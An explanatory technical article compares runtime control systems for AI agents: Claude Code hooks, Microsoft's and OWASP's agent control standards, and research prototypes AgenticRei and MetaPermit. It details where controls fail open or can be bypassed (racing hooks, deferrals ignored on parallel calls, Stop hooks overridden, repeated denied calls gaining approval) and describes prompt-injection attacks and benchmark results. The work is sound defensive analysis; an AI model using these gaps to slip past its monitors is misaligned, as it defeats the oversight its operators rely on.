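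Both `allow` and `ask` have exceptions. If an MCP server marks a tool as requiring user interaction, a hook can't skip the prompt with `allow`, because Claude Code can't confirm that the hook consulted anyone. In auto mode, `ask` has no effect on the tool that subagents use to deliver their reports. That call runs without a prompt even if the auto-mode classifier flags it, and only `deny` stops it.

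For a strict ban, Anthropic recommends a permission rule rather than a hook. One reason is that the filter that decides whether a shell command starts a hook is best-effort. Another is that hooks run only on tool calls. When a user types `@` followed by a file name, Claude Code inserts the file's contents into the prompt without calling the `Read` tool, so a hook on `Read` never runs. A deny rule on `Read` covers this case.

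### Changing the arguments

To remove the customer's phone number from the email, a hook can return `updatedInput`:

```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "ask",
    "updatedInput": {
      "to": "consultant@example.org",
      "body": "Sales rose in the third quarter. Contact: [removed]"
    }
  }
}
```

This object replaces all of the call's arguments, so the hook has to repeat the ones it isn't changing. If it returned only `body`, the email would have no recipient.

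The accompanying decision determines who checks the new version. With `allow`, Claude Code approves the changed email automatically, and with `ask`, it shows the changed email to the user. If the hook returns no decision, the change still applies and the email goes through the normal permission checks. With `defer`, Claude Code discards the change.

Static permission rules apply to the new arguments. If a hook redirects a file write from one folder to another, a deny rule on the second folder blocks the write. Other hooks run at the same time as the hook making the change, so they see the original arguments. A hook that denies emails containing a phone number will block an email even if another hook is removing the number. A hook that checks recipients can approve the original recipient while another hook changes the address to someone else's.

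Two hooks may also both change the email. Suppose one removes the phone number and the other replaces the consultant's address with an internal one. Anthropic states that the last hook to finish takes effect and that the order is non-deterministic. Since each hook started from the original email and returns a complete set of arguments, only one change survives:

| Last to finish | Recipient | Phone number in the email? |
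|---|---|---|
| The hook that removes the number | The consultant | No |
| The hook that replaces the address | The internal colleague | Yes |

The company wanted an email that omitted the number and went to an internal address, and neither order produces it. The result can also vary from day to day if, say, the address hook depends on a directory server that is sometimes slow. If both hooks return `allow`, nobody gets a prompt that might reveal the problem.

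Anthropic advises against having more than one hook modify the same tool's input. A team can follow this advice by putting all the edits in one script that applies them in a fixed order. This is harder when the hooks come from different places, such as a plugin and a company's managed settings, because their authors may not know about each other.

Crush, another coding agent for the terminal, merges input changes in the order the hooks appear in its configuration. Merging can preserve both edits here because one changes `body` and the other changes `to`. If two hooks edit the same argument, one edit may still overwrite the other, but the result doesn't depend on which script finishes first.

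### Reviewing a call that has changed

Rewriting also causes a problem in auto mode. Anthropic's server reviews each call using the arguments the model wrote. If a hook then changes them, the call that runs is not the one the server approved. An attacker who controlled the hook could get a harmless email approved and then send a different one. A hook could also turn a safe command into a dangerous one by mistake.

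Claude Code's answer is that it can deny the changed call and have the model submit it again. For the email, the exchange looks like this:

1. The model requests the email with the phone number in it, and the server reviews that version.
2. The hook removes the number and returns `updatedInput` without a decision.
3. Claude Code denies the call. In some types of session, the refusal explains that a hook changed the input after auto mode reviewed it.
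4. The model requests the email again, this time without the number, and the server reviews the new version.
5. The hook runs again. It can still deny the call or send it to the user, but Claude Code drops any further change to the arguments.
6. If the checks pass, Claude Code sends exactly the email that the server reviewed.

The restriction in the fifth step applies if the model repeats the changed arguments exactly in its next response. Without this restriction, some hooks would never let the exchange finish. For example, a hook that adds a legal notice to every email would add a second notice when the model resubmits the email, which would then need another review.

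This procedure requires at least one more model response, and enforcement then depends partly on what the model does. The model might not retry after the refusal, or it might rephrase the email instead of repeating it. It can also only repeat arguments that are in its context, so the procedure doesn't suit hooks that insert a password or access key that should be kept from the model.

The refusal includes this explanation in interactive terminal and VS Code sessions connected directly to Anthropic's API. In those sessions, a hook script in a settings or plugin file can usually change shell commands and file edits without a denial. This doesn't cover emails sent through an MCP server. A denial can also occur if a hook changed an earlier call in the same response, or if a shell command includes a request to run outside its sandbox.

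A hook can also return `allow` with the changed arguments, which approves them automatically. This is reasonable when the edit is simple and well tested, such as redirecting all file writes to a scratch folder. For less predictable edits, `ask` is safer because the user sees the changed arguments before they run.

### Deferring a call and resuming it

Claude Code's `defer` is for programs that run it in the background and have their own way of consulting people. Suppose a company's reporting system starts Claude Code every Monday, and a manager must approve any email to an outsider. Nobody is sitting at the terminal, so the system does the following:

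1. The model requests the email, and the hook returns `defer`.
2. Claude Code doesn't send the email. It ends the turn with the stop reason `tool_deferred` and keeps the pending call in the session's transcript.
3. The reporting system reads the call's name and arguments from the result and shows them to the manager in its own interface.
4. Once the manager has answered, the reporting system starts Claude Code again with the session's identifier.
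5. Claude Code runs the hook again on the same call. The hook looks up the manager's answer and returns `allow` or `deny`. With `allow`, it can also return an edited version of the email.
6. If the hook returned `allow` and no permission rule objects, Claude Code sends the email and the model continues.

As with XACML's missing-attribute method, the second evaluation could also check the manager's authority to approve emails. But the hook has to get the answer from somewhere, such as a file or database that the reporting system updates.

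Claude Code sets no time limit on a deferral, but by default it deletes the stored session after 30 days, so the system can't resume the session if approval takes longer. If the manager still hasn't answered when the system resumes the session, the hook can defer again. The system must not include a new prompt in that case, because the model would answer the prompt without the tool's result, and the call wouldn't run.

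The calling program also has to set the permission mode again when it resumes a run, because Claude Code generally doesn't restore the original mode. If the mail server is disconnected when the run resumes, the hook doesn't run. Claude Code returns a different stop reason, and the calling program must either reconnect the server and resume, or explicitly drop the call.

The limits on when `defer` works matter more for safety. It works only in non-interactive runs, and only if the model makes a single tool call in the turn. In an interactive session, Claude Code logs a warning and ignores the hook's result. If the model requests the email and a file read together, Claude Code also ignores the deferral, and the email goes through the normal permission checks.

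Whether the rule works therefore depends partly on how many calls the model makes at once. If the company has an allow rule for `send_email` and the model makes that call alongside another, the email can go out without the manager's approval. The company can prevent this by leaving the email tool off its allow list and choosing a permission mode that doesn't approve it automatically. If a deferral is ignored, Claude Code then prompts for permission or refuses the call. The hook's own `allow` still lets an approved email through when the session resumes.

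When one hook defers and another asks, the published ranking puts `defer` above `ask`, but it doesn't establish whether the `ask` takes effect if Claude Code then ignores the deferral. A team that needs the prompt should test this combination or write an ask rule in its settings.

### Which hooks fail open

A crashed hook normally fails open, but the effect of a timeout depends on the event and on whether the hook is a script or a callback in a developer's program.

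| When the hook runs | A script times out | A callback times out |
|---|---|---|
| Before a tool call | The call continues to the permission checks | Claude Code blocks the call |
| When someone submits a prompt | The model receives the prompt | Claude Code blocks the prompt |
| After a tool call | The model receives the original result | The model receives the original result |
| Before a requested change of model | Claude Code blocks the change | Claude Code blocks the change |
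| When the agent is about to finish | The agent finishes | The agent finishes |

Anthropic explains that callbacks on prompts block when they time out because they may be acting as a policy gate. A script could also be a policy gate, but scripts are used for formatting code and writing logs too, and users would probably object if a slow log server stopped all their work. If a script that runs before a tool call hangs, the user waits ten minutes by default, and then the call goes ahead without the script's check.

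A crash and a timeout can also have different outcomes for the same event. If a script that runs before a model change times out, Claude Code blocks the change, but if the script exits with code 1 without returning valid JSON, the change goes ahead.

The `onFailure` setting, which makes a failed hook block the action, covers scripts and web requests, but not scripts that run in the background. Anthropic doesn't list it among the options for hooks that call an MCP tool. The setting is also stricter about exit codes, so a script that prints `allow` but exits with 1 counts as a failure.

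Some configurations fail closed by accident. On a Windows computer without Git Bash, a failing script can block a tool call even if nobody has set `onFailure`. After someone installs Git for Windows, the same failure can let the call through. Setting `onFailure` avoids this.

`onFailure` can't make redaction fail closed. If a hook that masks a tool's result crashes, "block" has the same effect as exit code 2. After a tool call, that only shows the model an error message, so the model still receives the unmasked result. A hook on the `PostToolBatch` event, which fires after all the calls in a batch and before the model's next turn, could serve as a backstop. The hook receives the results the model is about to see and can stop the agent if they still contain a phone number. The unmasked text remains in the conversation, however, so someone would have to start a new session.

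### Masking the screen or the tool's result

One of Claude Code's two kinds of masking is a hook on the `MessageDisplay` event, which changes how the model's messages appear on the screen. Anthropic suggests using it to redact access keys or internal server names. The model, the transcript and the verbose display still keep the original text, and if the hook fails, the normal display shows it too. The hook doesn't process tool results or what the user types.

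Display masking could help someone sharing their screen in a meeting, but the model still has the customer's phone number and could use it in its next email.

To keep the number from the model, a hook has to run after the database query and return `updatedToolOutput`. For a query made through the shell tool, `Bash`, it might return this:

```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PostToolUse",
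    "updatedToolOutput": {
      "stdout": "Acme Ltd, phone: [redacted]",
      "stderr": "",
      "interrupted": false,
      "isImage": false
    }
  }
}
```

The replacement must have the same structure as the tool's normal output. If the hook returned only the masked line as plain text, Claude Code would ignore it and give the model the original output, including the phone number, even though the hook had run without crashing. For MCP tools, Claude Code passes the replacement on without checking its structure.

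A hook that runs after a tool call can also return `decision: "block"`. This adds the hook's reason next to the result, but the model still sees the original result, despite the option's name. Anthropic warns that if a hook strips error details from a result, the model may proceed on a false assumption, such as believing that a failed query found no customers.

### Ending the run, or keeping it going

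The field that halts the agent is `continue`. A hook can return it with a message for the user:

```json
{ "continue": false, "stopReason": "Possible data leak. Check the draft email." }
```

It takes precedence over the hook's other decision fields. The user sees the message, and the model sees it too if the user later continues the conversation. The field works both before and after tool calls, but some events ignore it, including the one that fires when the agent creates a task. A `PermissionRequest` hook has a separate `interrupt` option, which stops the agent when the hook denies a call.

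Some denials also end the agent's turn without either field. Besides scripts, Claude Code supports prompt hooks, which send a yes-or-no question about the call to a Claude model. According to Anthropic, if the model answers no before a tool call, Claude Code denies the call and by default ends the turn. With `continueOnBlock` set to true, it instead returns the reason to the agent, which can then try something else. This was the default before version 2.1.210, so a team that upgraded without changing its rules would have had the same denial end the turn.

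Hooks can also prevent the agent from finishing. They can therefore enforce the rule that every payment must have a log entry before the agent finishes. A hook on the `Stop` event checks the log when the agent is about to finish. If an entry is missing, the hook exits with code 2, and the model receives the hook's explanation and continues working.

Despite this enforcement, a payment can still go unlogged. After a hook has kept the agent going eight times in a row, Claude Code overrides it and lets the agent finish. The count resets whenever the agent calls a tool, so an agent that is still trying to write the entry can continue. `Stop` hooks also don't run if the user interrupts the agent, and `onFailure` has no effect on them.

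## Two agent control standards: rewriting as a verdict or as an attachment

In Claude Code, a hook can attach an edit to a decision. For example, it can return `ask` with changed arguments, so the user reviews an email after the hook has removed the phone number. A rule language can also make editing a separate decision, alongside allow and deny. Microsoft moved from the first design to the second during 2026, and in the newer version a single answer can't both edit an email and ask a manager about it.

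### Two specifications with the same initials

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification and the Agent Control Standard are both abbreviated ACS. TechIntelPro's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for AI Governance* names Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, as a co-creator of the Agent Control Standard. Version 0.1.0 of the standard became public on 27 May 2026, according to *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026). The standard has since joined the GenAI Security Project of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance (OWASP, *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*).

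The two standards cover different parts of a system. Microsoft supplies a decision point, which evaluates policies written in general-purpose policy languages such as Rego and Cedar. A manifest file sets which policy applies at each stage of the agent's work, and the host, the application running the agent, enforces the decision. The OWASP standard defines the messages between an agent and a separate decision point, the Guardian Agent. Whoever builds the Guardian chooses how it reaches its decisions.

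A company could therefore run Microsoft's decision point inside a Guardian, but the two sets of answers don't quite match:

| What should happen to the email | Microsoft's current verdict | OWASP disposition |
|---|---|---|
| It goes out | `allow` | `allow` |
| It goes out with a warning | `warn` | – |
| It doesn't go out | `deny` | `deny` |
| It goes out changed | `transform` | `modify` |
| A person decides | `escalate` | `ask` |
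| It waits for more information | – | `defer` |

The Guardian would have to turn `warn` into `allow` and record the warning itself. Neither list includes *halt*, so the agent's developer decides whether a denial also ends the run.

### From effects to a fifth verdict

When Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification in June 2026, a policy could return allow, warn, deny or escalate, and redaction was a separate *effect*. The specification's *AGENTS.md*, a guide for contributors, limits an effect to the value under evaluation, such as the email's arguments. The host applies an effect only if the verdict permits effects, and a runtime error produces a denial with no effects.

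Effects resemble XACML's obligations, but Microsoft built them into the shared core of its software instead of leaving their meaning to private agreement.

Microsoft then made the specification the policy layer of its Agent Governance Toolkit, a package of security software for agents. The toolkit's version, described in *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, removes the original's effects and adds `transform` as a fifth verdict. Every answer has exactly one `decision`, and a `transform` decision must come with a description of the change.

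An answer can still carry other attachments, including a reason, a message for the host, supporting evidence and labels for the data a tool produces. For example, a policy could allow a database query and label the result as customer data. If the host stores that label and submits it with later calls, a policy on sending email can take it into account. Storing the label is optional, like following advice in XACML. If the host drops it, the email policy treats the later call like any other.

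The sample manifest in Microsoft's announcement and the toolkit's version with `transform` are both labeled 0.3.1-beta, so the version number doesn't distinguish the two designs. A policy written for the older design might return `allow` with a redaction effect. If the newer runtime rejected the unfamiliar field, it would block the email. If it ignored the field, the email would go out with the phone number in it. Microsoft still labels the toolkit's version a public preview and warns that the manifest may change, so policy authors should test this case before relying on it.

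### Three emails through the decision point

Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* runs three calls to `send_email` through a short Rego policy. Before each call, the host submits the tool's name and arguments and receives a verdict.

| Recipient | Body | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer at `example.com` | A notice that the case is ready | `allow` | The email goes out unchanged |
| The same customer | The same notice with a tracking token | `transform` | The email goes out with the token masked |
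| A partner at `example.net` | A greeting | `deny` | The email function never runs |

For the second email, the verdict contains a path to the `body` argument and a new value for it. The host replaces only that argument and leaves the recipient unchanged. Claude Code's `updatedInput`, by contrast, has to repeat every argument.

However, the new value in the tutorial is a fixed sentence. If the agent wrote "Your refund has failed" and included a tracking token, the customer would read that their case was ready. This is harmless in a demonstration, but a real policy should compute the new text from the old.

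For the third email, the host receives an exception containing the reason for the denial. The tutorial's program catches the exception and prints the reason. A program that didn't catch it would crash, so whether a `deny` blocks only that call or ends the whole run depends on the application.

A denial can also come after the tool has run. In Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths*, a banking agent must not read the records of high-risk customers without authorization, but the risk level appears only in the record. The rule therefore checks the tool's result and can deny it before the model sees the record. On 72 synthetic prompts, the agent broke the requirement in 8% of cases without the rule, 6% with a stricter prompt and none with the rule. It didn't refuse any legitimate requests in any condition.

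The gap between 8% and 6% is only one or two prompts, so the stricter prompt may not have helped. A rule that checks a field is bound to do well when that field determines the correct decision. These results support blocking outside the model, but they don't measure how well agents work when the policy rewrites their calls or sends them to a person.

### Errors the decision point can't see

Microsoft describes its decision point as failing closed. In the tutorial's last step, the reader changes the manifest so that the path to the tool's name does not resolve, and the runtime denies the call.

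A similar mistake inside the policy has the opposite effect. Suppose a developer renames the email tool's `to` argument to `recipient` but doesn't update the policy. In Rego, a missing field makes a condition undefined rather than causing an error. The rule against external recipients therefore doesn't match, and the tutorial's policy falls back on its default, `allow`. The runtime receives a valid verdict, so it has no failure to act on. Making `deny` the default and listing the permitted emails would avoid this.

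The tutorial's two rules can also conflict. An email to the partner at `example.net` that contains a tracking token matches both the `deny` rule and the `transform` rule. Rego doesn't let the policy's `verdict` have two different values, so the evaluation fails, and the runtime turns the failure into a denial. The email is still blocked, but the recorded reason is a runtime error instead of the external recipient.

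The accidental result is worse for other pairs of rules. If one rule transforms emails and another escalates them, an email matching both is denied, which neither rule's author wanted. The manifest binds only one policy to each stage, so no combining algorithm resolves the conflict. The policy's author has to rank the rules inside the policy.

### An email that needs both an edit and an approval

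Suppose the company wants to strip phone numbers from every email and have a manager approve any email to an outsider. In Rego, the author can rank the two rules with `else`. Leaving out the definitions of the conditions, the policy might be:

```rego
default verdict := {"decision": "allow"}

verdict := {
  "decision": "transform",
  "transform": {
    "path": "$policy_target.body",
    "value": body_without_phone_numbers
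  }
} if {
  has_phone_number
} else := {"decision": "escalate"} if {
  outside_recipient
}
```

The sales summary for the consultant meets both conditions. The policy returns `transform`, and a host that works like the tutorial's sends the edited email immediately, without showing it to a manager. If the author swaps the rules, the manager sees the original email, and approving it sends the customer's phone number to the consultant.

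| Design | What the manager reviews | What the consultant receives |
|---|---|---|
| `transform` ranked first | Nothing | The edited email |
| `escalate` ranked first | The original email | The original email, if approved |
| `transform`, then a second evaluation | The edited email | The edited email, if approved |

The older design could have expressed this in one answer, as `escalate` with a redaction effect, if `escalate` was one of the verdicts that permit effects. The contributor guide doesn't list those verdicts.

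With the newer design, the host can get the same result by evaluating the call twice. It applies the edit and submits the changed email as a new call. The phone number is gone, so the first rule no longer matches and the policy returns `escalate`. The decision point stores nothing between evaluations, so it needs no special support for this, but the host's developer has to write the loop. The edited email must also no longer meet the condition that triggered the edit. With a hook that adds a legal notice to every email, for example, the loop would never end.

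The edit has to come before the approval because Microsoft's contributor guide requires an approval to be tied to the exact input the policy evaluated. An approval for the original email wouldn't cover the edited one.

The two rules often don't conflict, because they apply at different times. When the agent queries the customer database, the policy can return `escalate` before the query and `transform` on its result, since these are separate evaluations with their own verdicts. The rules conflict only when one would escalate and the other would transform the same value at the same moment.

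An edit is harder to overlook when it is a verdict, which probably outweighs the extra loop. A developer who handles `allow` by running the original call can easily miss an attached effect, and the phone number then leaks without any error. With a separate `transform` verdict, a host that blocks verdicts it doesn't recognize will keep the number private. Anyone analysing the policy's decisions can also tell an edited email from an ordinary permitted one, whereas XACML's Permit alone doesn't distinguish them.

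### Escalating when nobody can approve

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* requires the host to route an `escalate` verdict to an approval backend, the system the company uses to reach a person. If no backend is available, the host must fail closed. At a company that hasn't set one up, `escalate` therefore has the same effect as `deny`, and the email to the consultant never goes out.

Whether the email waits for approval depends on the host, because the decision point does nothing more after it returns `escalate`. A host whose code blocks calls only on `deny` would send the email without approval.

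A backend may also exist but get no reply, for example because a manager is on holiday. The toolkit handles this case separately, since the toolkit's code reference, Agent Control Specification's *Crate agent_control_specification_core*, lists an on-timeout option among the approval settings. A company that has tested what happens without a backend should still check what this option does.

### The toolkit's earlier policy engine

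A few weeks before the announcement, the toolkit's rule language was more limited. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft dated 16 May, defines four actions: `allow`, `deny`, `audit` and `block`. `block` is another name for `deny`, and `audit` permits a call but requires a log entry for review. The language has no action for asking a person or rewriting a call.

By default, the engine sorts rules by priority and applies the first match. The draft also defines strategies for resolving conflicts between policies. Suppose a policy for one sales agent allows emails to consultants with priority 50, and a company-wide policy blocks all outside email with priority 10:

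| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| Any denial wins | Blocked |
| Any permission wins | Allowed |
| The highest priority wins (the default) | Allowed |
| The policy with the narrowest scope wins | Allowed |

The first two strategies depend on whether a candidate allows or denies, while the other two pick the winner by priority or scope, whatever its action. None of them gives `audit` precedence over `allow`. If an `audit` rule competes with a plain `allow` of higher priority under the default strategy, the `allow` wins and the call isn't marked for review. The engine wouldn't report a conflict, because the draft defines a conflict as a mix of allowing and denying, and `audit` counts as allowing. The engine does keep an audit entry for every decision, but the entry for this call would read `allow`.

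Policies in the draft can sit in nested folders, and a rule in a subfolder can't replace a parent folder's denial of the same name. Microsoft calls this a security invariant. As written, though, the author of the subfolder's policy can get around it by giving an `allow` rule a different name and a higher priority. The engine adds that rule to the list, and under the default order it matches first. The author could also set `inherit: false`, which drops the parent policies. Under another clause of the draft, a denial from any source blocks the action, but the default evaluation order doesn't ensure this.

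#### Rewriting and approval outside the rules

The engine can rewrite calls through *interceptors*, pieces of code that check each tool call. An interceptor returns whether the call is allowed and, optionally, `modified_arguments`. In May, then, rewriting was an attachment to a yes-or-no answer. Interceptors can form a chain in which all of them must allow the call, but the draft doesn't specify whether the second interceptor receives the first one's changes. If not, the second may check a recipient that the first has already replaced.

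The approval setting, `require_human_approval`, applies to the whole policy. When it is on, the default interceptor denies every tool call at its first check and never consults a person. If a company turned it on so that a manager could review outside emails, its agent couldn't send internal emails or read files either. To get actual approvals, the company would have to replace the default interceptor. With `escalate`, a policy can at least single out the emails that need approval, and the host blocks only those if there is no backend.

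#### Two clauses about failure

The draft seems to contradict itself on errors. If none of its own rules match a call, the engine can consult external policy programs called backends, which are different from the later specification's approval backends. One clause requires the engine to skip a backend that returns an error and try the next. If they all return errors, the engine applies the default action, which is `allow` unless someone has changed it. A later clause requires a denial after any unhandled exception, explicitly including errors in communicating with external backends.

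The word "unhandled" may reconcile the clauses. If a backend catches its own failure and reports it in the `error` field, the engine skips that backend. If the failure escapes as an exception, the engine denies the call. But then the outcome depends on a programming detail. If the server that holds the company's email policy is down and the adapter catches the timeout, the engine lets the email to the consultant through, whereas if a cruder adapter crashes, the engine blocks it.

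This reading doesn't remove the whole contradiction either. The same later clause forbids the engine from allowing an action when it can't determine whether the action is permitted, which is the case when every backend has failed. Setting the default action to `deny` satisfies both clauses but requires writing a rule for everything the agent may do. The newer specification is simpler here because a failure to evaluate the policy always produces a denial.

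### Five dispositions in the OWASP standard

The OWASP standard began with fewer outcomes. An older README of the Agent Control Standard describes planned support only for "deny and modify operations" in its third version, and BriefGlance's launch coverage, *New Open Standard Aims to Tame Autonomous AI Agents for Enterprise Use*, lists allow, deny and modify. The documentation for version 0.1.0 still opens by describing a Guardian that can permit, deny or modify, but further down the same page it lists five dispositions, adding `ask` and `defer`.

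Every conforming system must support all five dispositions, each of which has its own required fields. Before the agent sends the email, it sends the Guardian a request containing an identifier, a timestamp, the standard's version and metadata. The Guardian rejects replayed requests, so an attacker can't reuse an old one, and answers valid requests with a disposition. Because `modify` is a separate disposition, the standard seems to share a limitation with Microsoft's `transform`, in that one answer can't combine "ask" and "redact". The mandatory core includes separate checks before and after a tool call, so a Guardian can still ask about a database query and then modify its result.

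Neither standard guarantees a full record of a rewrite. The OWASP core requires a hash chain that protects a session's history from tampering, but only an optional audit profile requires the chain to cover the content of each request. Microsoft's telemetry records that a transform took place but omits the tool's arguments and the replacement text. This keeps the phone number out of the logs, but an investigator who needs the agent's original text will have to find it elsewhere.

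#### What an agent should do with `defer`

A `defer` response can specify whether additional context, human approval or a timeout will settle the matter. It can also list the context the Guardian needs, set a time limit and name the decision that applies when the time runs out. A reviewer of version 0.1.0 pointed out in an issue filed with the ACS project that the standard doesn't explain what the agent should do with this information.

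Suppose the Guardian defers the email because it lacks information about whether the consultant has a contract. On one reading, the response is final, so the agent waits until the time limit and then applies the fallback decision, such as `deny`. It has no way to send the contract's details, so the list of required context is useless. On the other reading, the agent looks up the contract and sends the answer, and the Guardian evaluates the email again. That would need a message type for the answer and a way to link it to the original request, but version 0.1.0 defines neither.

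The reviewer prefers the second reading, because asking for context makes sense only if the agent can supply it. XACML's missing-attribute exchange works similarly, and it avoids the linking problem because the enforcement point submits a complete new request. The reviewer warns that until the standard settles the question, two conforming systems won't work together on any deferred decision.

`defer` also overlaps with `ask`. A Guardian can request a manager's approval by returning `ask`, or by returning `defer` with human approval as the method. The fallback decision after a deferral can also be `ask`, and the issue raises the case of an agent that has declared no ability to ask anyone.

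#### No decision, and no ability to modify

The two standards also differ when no decision arrives. *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations* (bar-capsule, 2026) says that the OWASP standard's default is to proceed and record an audit event. If the Guardian crashes while checking the email, the consultant still receives it and the company finds out afterwards. This keeps agents working through an outage, but it is a poor default for irreversible actions, and a company moving from Microsoft's specification might not expect it.

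The same discussion mentions a proposal to make `modify` recommended instead of mandatory. An agent could then conform to the standard without being able to edit its own calls. To get the phone number removed, a Guardian would have to deny the email and rely on the model to write another without the number, or ask a person, who might not be able to edit it either.

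## Duties placed on the agent: deontic policies and denials with instructions

A Guardian that can't edit an email has to rely on the model to fix it, and several research systems are designed to work this way. They give the model a duty along with a permission, or an instruction along with a refusal, whereas XACML's obligations bind the enforcement point.

### Permission, prohibition, obligation and dispensation

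Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, describe a prototype called AgenticRei. Its policies use Rei, a language based on deontic logic, which is the logic of what someone may or must do. One of the paper's examples, an agent that makes payments, uses all four of Rei's basic notions:

| Notion | Effect | For the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
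| Prohibition | Forbids an action | It may not make a high-value payment on its own |
| Permission | Allows an action | It may make the payment with a treasury officer's approval |
| Obligation | Requires an action | It must then file a report with a US financial-crime agency within 15 days |
| Dispensation | Lifts an obligation | It needn't file the report if the other party is legally exempt |

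An approved high-value payment falls under both the prohibition and the permission. Rei resolves this conflict with a priority between the two named rules. Another priority places the dispensation above the obligation. The system denies anything that no rule permits.

A policy author could also write the exemption as a condition on the obligation, as the draft of XACML 4.0 allows. A separate dispensation has the advantage that someone else can write it. For example, a legal department could waive the report for exempt parties without editing the payment team's rules.

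### Installing software and notifying the security officer

In another of the paper's examples, an agent may install software on a managed computer but must notify the chief information security officer (CISO). Simplified, the policy is:

```text
Ob_NotifyCISO:         Obligation
    action:            notify
    obligedTo:         the CISO

Perm_InstallSoftware:  Permission
    action:            install software
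    constraint:        the computer is managed
    provision:         Ob_NotifyCISO
```

The `provision` line attaches the duty to the permission. An installation then goes as follows:

1. The agent calls the installation tool, and the enforcement point intercepts the call.
2. The decision point finds the permission and returns PERMIT with the obligation.
3. The enforcement point runs the installation. Before the model receives the result, a component called the ObligationManager registers the duty with a deadline.
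4. The enforcement point adds the text of the duty to the tool's result.
5. The model reads the result and should now notify the CISO.
6. If the deadline passes without a notification, the ObligationManager triggers an escalation callback, which is code that the company can use to alert someone.

The paper describes the installation as permitted only if the agent accepts the duty, but the agent is never asked to accept it in this sequence. The software is already installed when the model first reads about the CISO. If the model doesn't carry out the duty, the callback can raise an alarm, but the software stays on the computer.

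Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that issuing a duty is deterministic but fulfilling it is not. They treat fulfilment as behaviour to monitor through deadlines and later audits, as organisations do with their staff. However, an employee is usually still there when a report falls due after 15 days, while an agent's run may have ended within minutes, so something would have to restart the agent and remind it of the duty.

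The ObligationManager also needs evidence that the agent has done its duty, since a model can write "I have notified the CISO" without having sent the notification. The paper leaves this for future work and proposes that the CISO's system issue a signed receipt, which AgenticRei would store next to the obligation. A simpler check would look for the notification among the agent's later tool calls, because they pass through the same enforcement point.

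The evaluation covers only speed. A decision takes less than 10 milliseconds, most of it spent on communication between components. Joshi and colleagues didn't test how often a model carries out a duty that it finds in a tool's result.

An agent may not reliably carry out duties that it receives in tool results. Attackers hide instructions there, so developers try to make models ignore commands in tool results. A model that has learned to ignore "forward this file to Eve" may also ignore "notify the CISO". A model that follows such commands more readily might carry out a duty that an attacker had forged. Delivering duties through a channel that tools can't write to would be safer.

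For this duty, the company would do better to have the enforcement point send the notification, as it would under XACML. The model is more useful when the duty requires something only it can supply, such as an explanation of why it needed the software. Even then, the enforcement point could refuse the agent's next calls until the explanation has gone out.

### Do Rego and Cedar lack obligations?

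Joshi and colleagues argue that the policy languages Rego and Cedar have no obligation construct. For Cedar, this is literally true. According to the documentation of Cedar, its engine answers Allow or Deny and lists the policies that determined the answer. But a policy can also carry annotations, which Cedar ignores during evaluation and other software can read. A company could therefore write:

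```cedar
@on_permit("notify_ciso")
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"install",
  resource is ManagedComputer
);
```

When Cedar allows an installation, the enforcement point would look up the policy that allowed it, read the annotation and notify the CISO. A Rego policy can return structured data, such as the `transform` verdict in Microsoft's specification, so the policy's author could include a list of duties with the decision.

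These are private conventions. An enforcement point that doesn't know about the Cedar annotation installs the software without notifying anyone, whereas a deny-biased XACML enforcement point blocks a call if it doesn't recognize an attached obligation.

XACML products attach duties to permissions, so the paper goes too far when it reports no known production engine that does this. For example, Axiomatics' *Obligations and advice* documents a policy language in which a permit can carry obligations to notify a patient and log the access. Elsewhere, Joshi and colleagues accept that XACML has obligations but object that they are addressed to the enforcement point and have no lifecycle. This objection better describes what AgenticRei adds, which is deadlines, tracking and dispensations.

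### MetaPermit: a refusal that includes an instruction

Each rule in *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) has a condition, a verdict of allow or deny, and a message that gives the agent instructions. A language model answers five fixed questions about every tool call, such as whether the tool serves the user's goal and whether the user's request justifies the arguments. The conditions refer to these answers rather than to particular tools. The first of the nine ordered rules to match decides the verdict, and the last rule denies all remaining calls.

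In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. Her transaction history contains a note from an attacker, Eve, who poses as Alice and tells the agent to send the money to Eve. If the agent tries to do so, MetaPermit finds that the payment tool fits Alice's goal but the recipient doesn't. It denies the call and, in place of the tool's result, returns an explanation that the input doesn't match the request and an instruction to make only the calls that the original goal needs. The agent can then pay Bob, which a later rule allows.

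If the user's request is ambiguous and the action is risky, the denial includes an instruction for the agent to clarify the request with the user. This resembles *ask*, except that the model has to ask the user itself. If it doesn't, the call stays blocked, but the user may never learn why.

Ma and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks in which agents encounter injected instructions while working. There were 7,545 attack cases per model:

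| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, MetaPermit | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, MetaPermit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.85% | 0.08% | 62.77% | 53.92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.49% | 0.00% | 62.37% | 50.13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.01% | 1.50% | 45.63% | 31.94% |

The 0.08% consists of six cases in which the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning, so no attack took effect. The two larger models completed at most 42% of tasks with the rival defences CaMeL and IPIGuard.

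Most of the lost tasks came from AgentDyn, where instructions from third parties are sometimes useful. On its GitHub tasks, completion with Qwen3-235B fell from 69% to 19%, probably because MetaPermit requires the user's request to justify a call's arguments. That requirement is hard to meet when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a file. If the rules forbid a call that the task needs, the agent can't complete the task even with a helpful message.

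If an agent repeats a denied call, the same rules apply, but the answers to the five questions can change. When Ma and colleagues submitted each of 50 queries 20 times, only 42% got the same verdict every time. An agent might therefore get a borderline call approved by repeating it. Clear attacks were much less likely to succeed. In a separate test, MetaPermit blocked all 95 malicious calls, even when injected text contained the allow rule and instructions on which answers to give.

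### Refusals with and without an explanation

To isolate the effect of the messages, Ma and colleagues reran 70 attack cases chosen because they led to denials. The rules stayed the same, and only the agent's information about a denial changed:

| What the agent receives | Tasks completed | Tasks completed after a denial | Denied runs with a further denial | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
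| The rule's own message | 60.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 0% |
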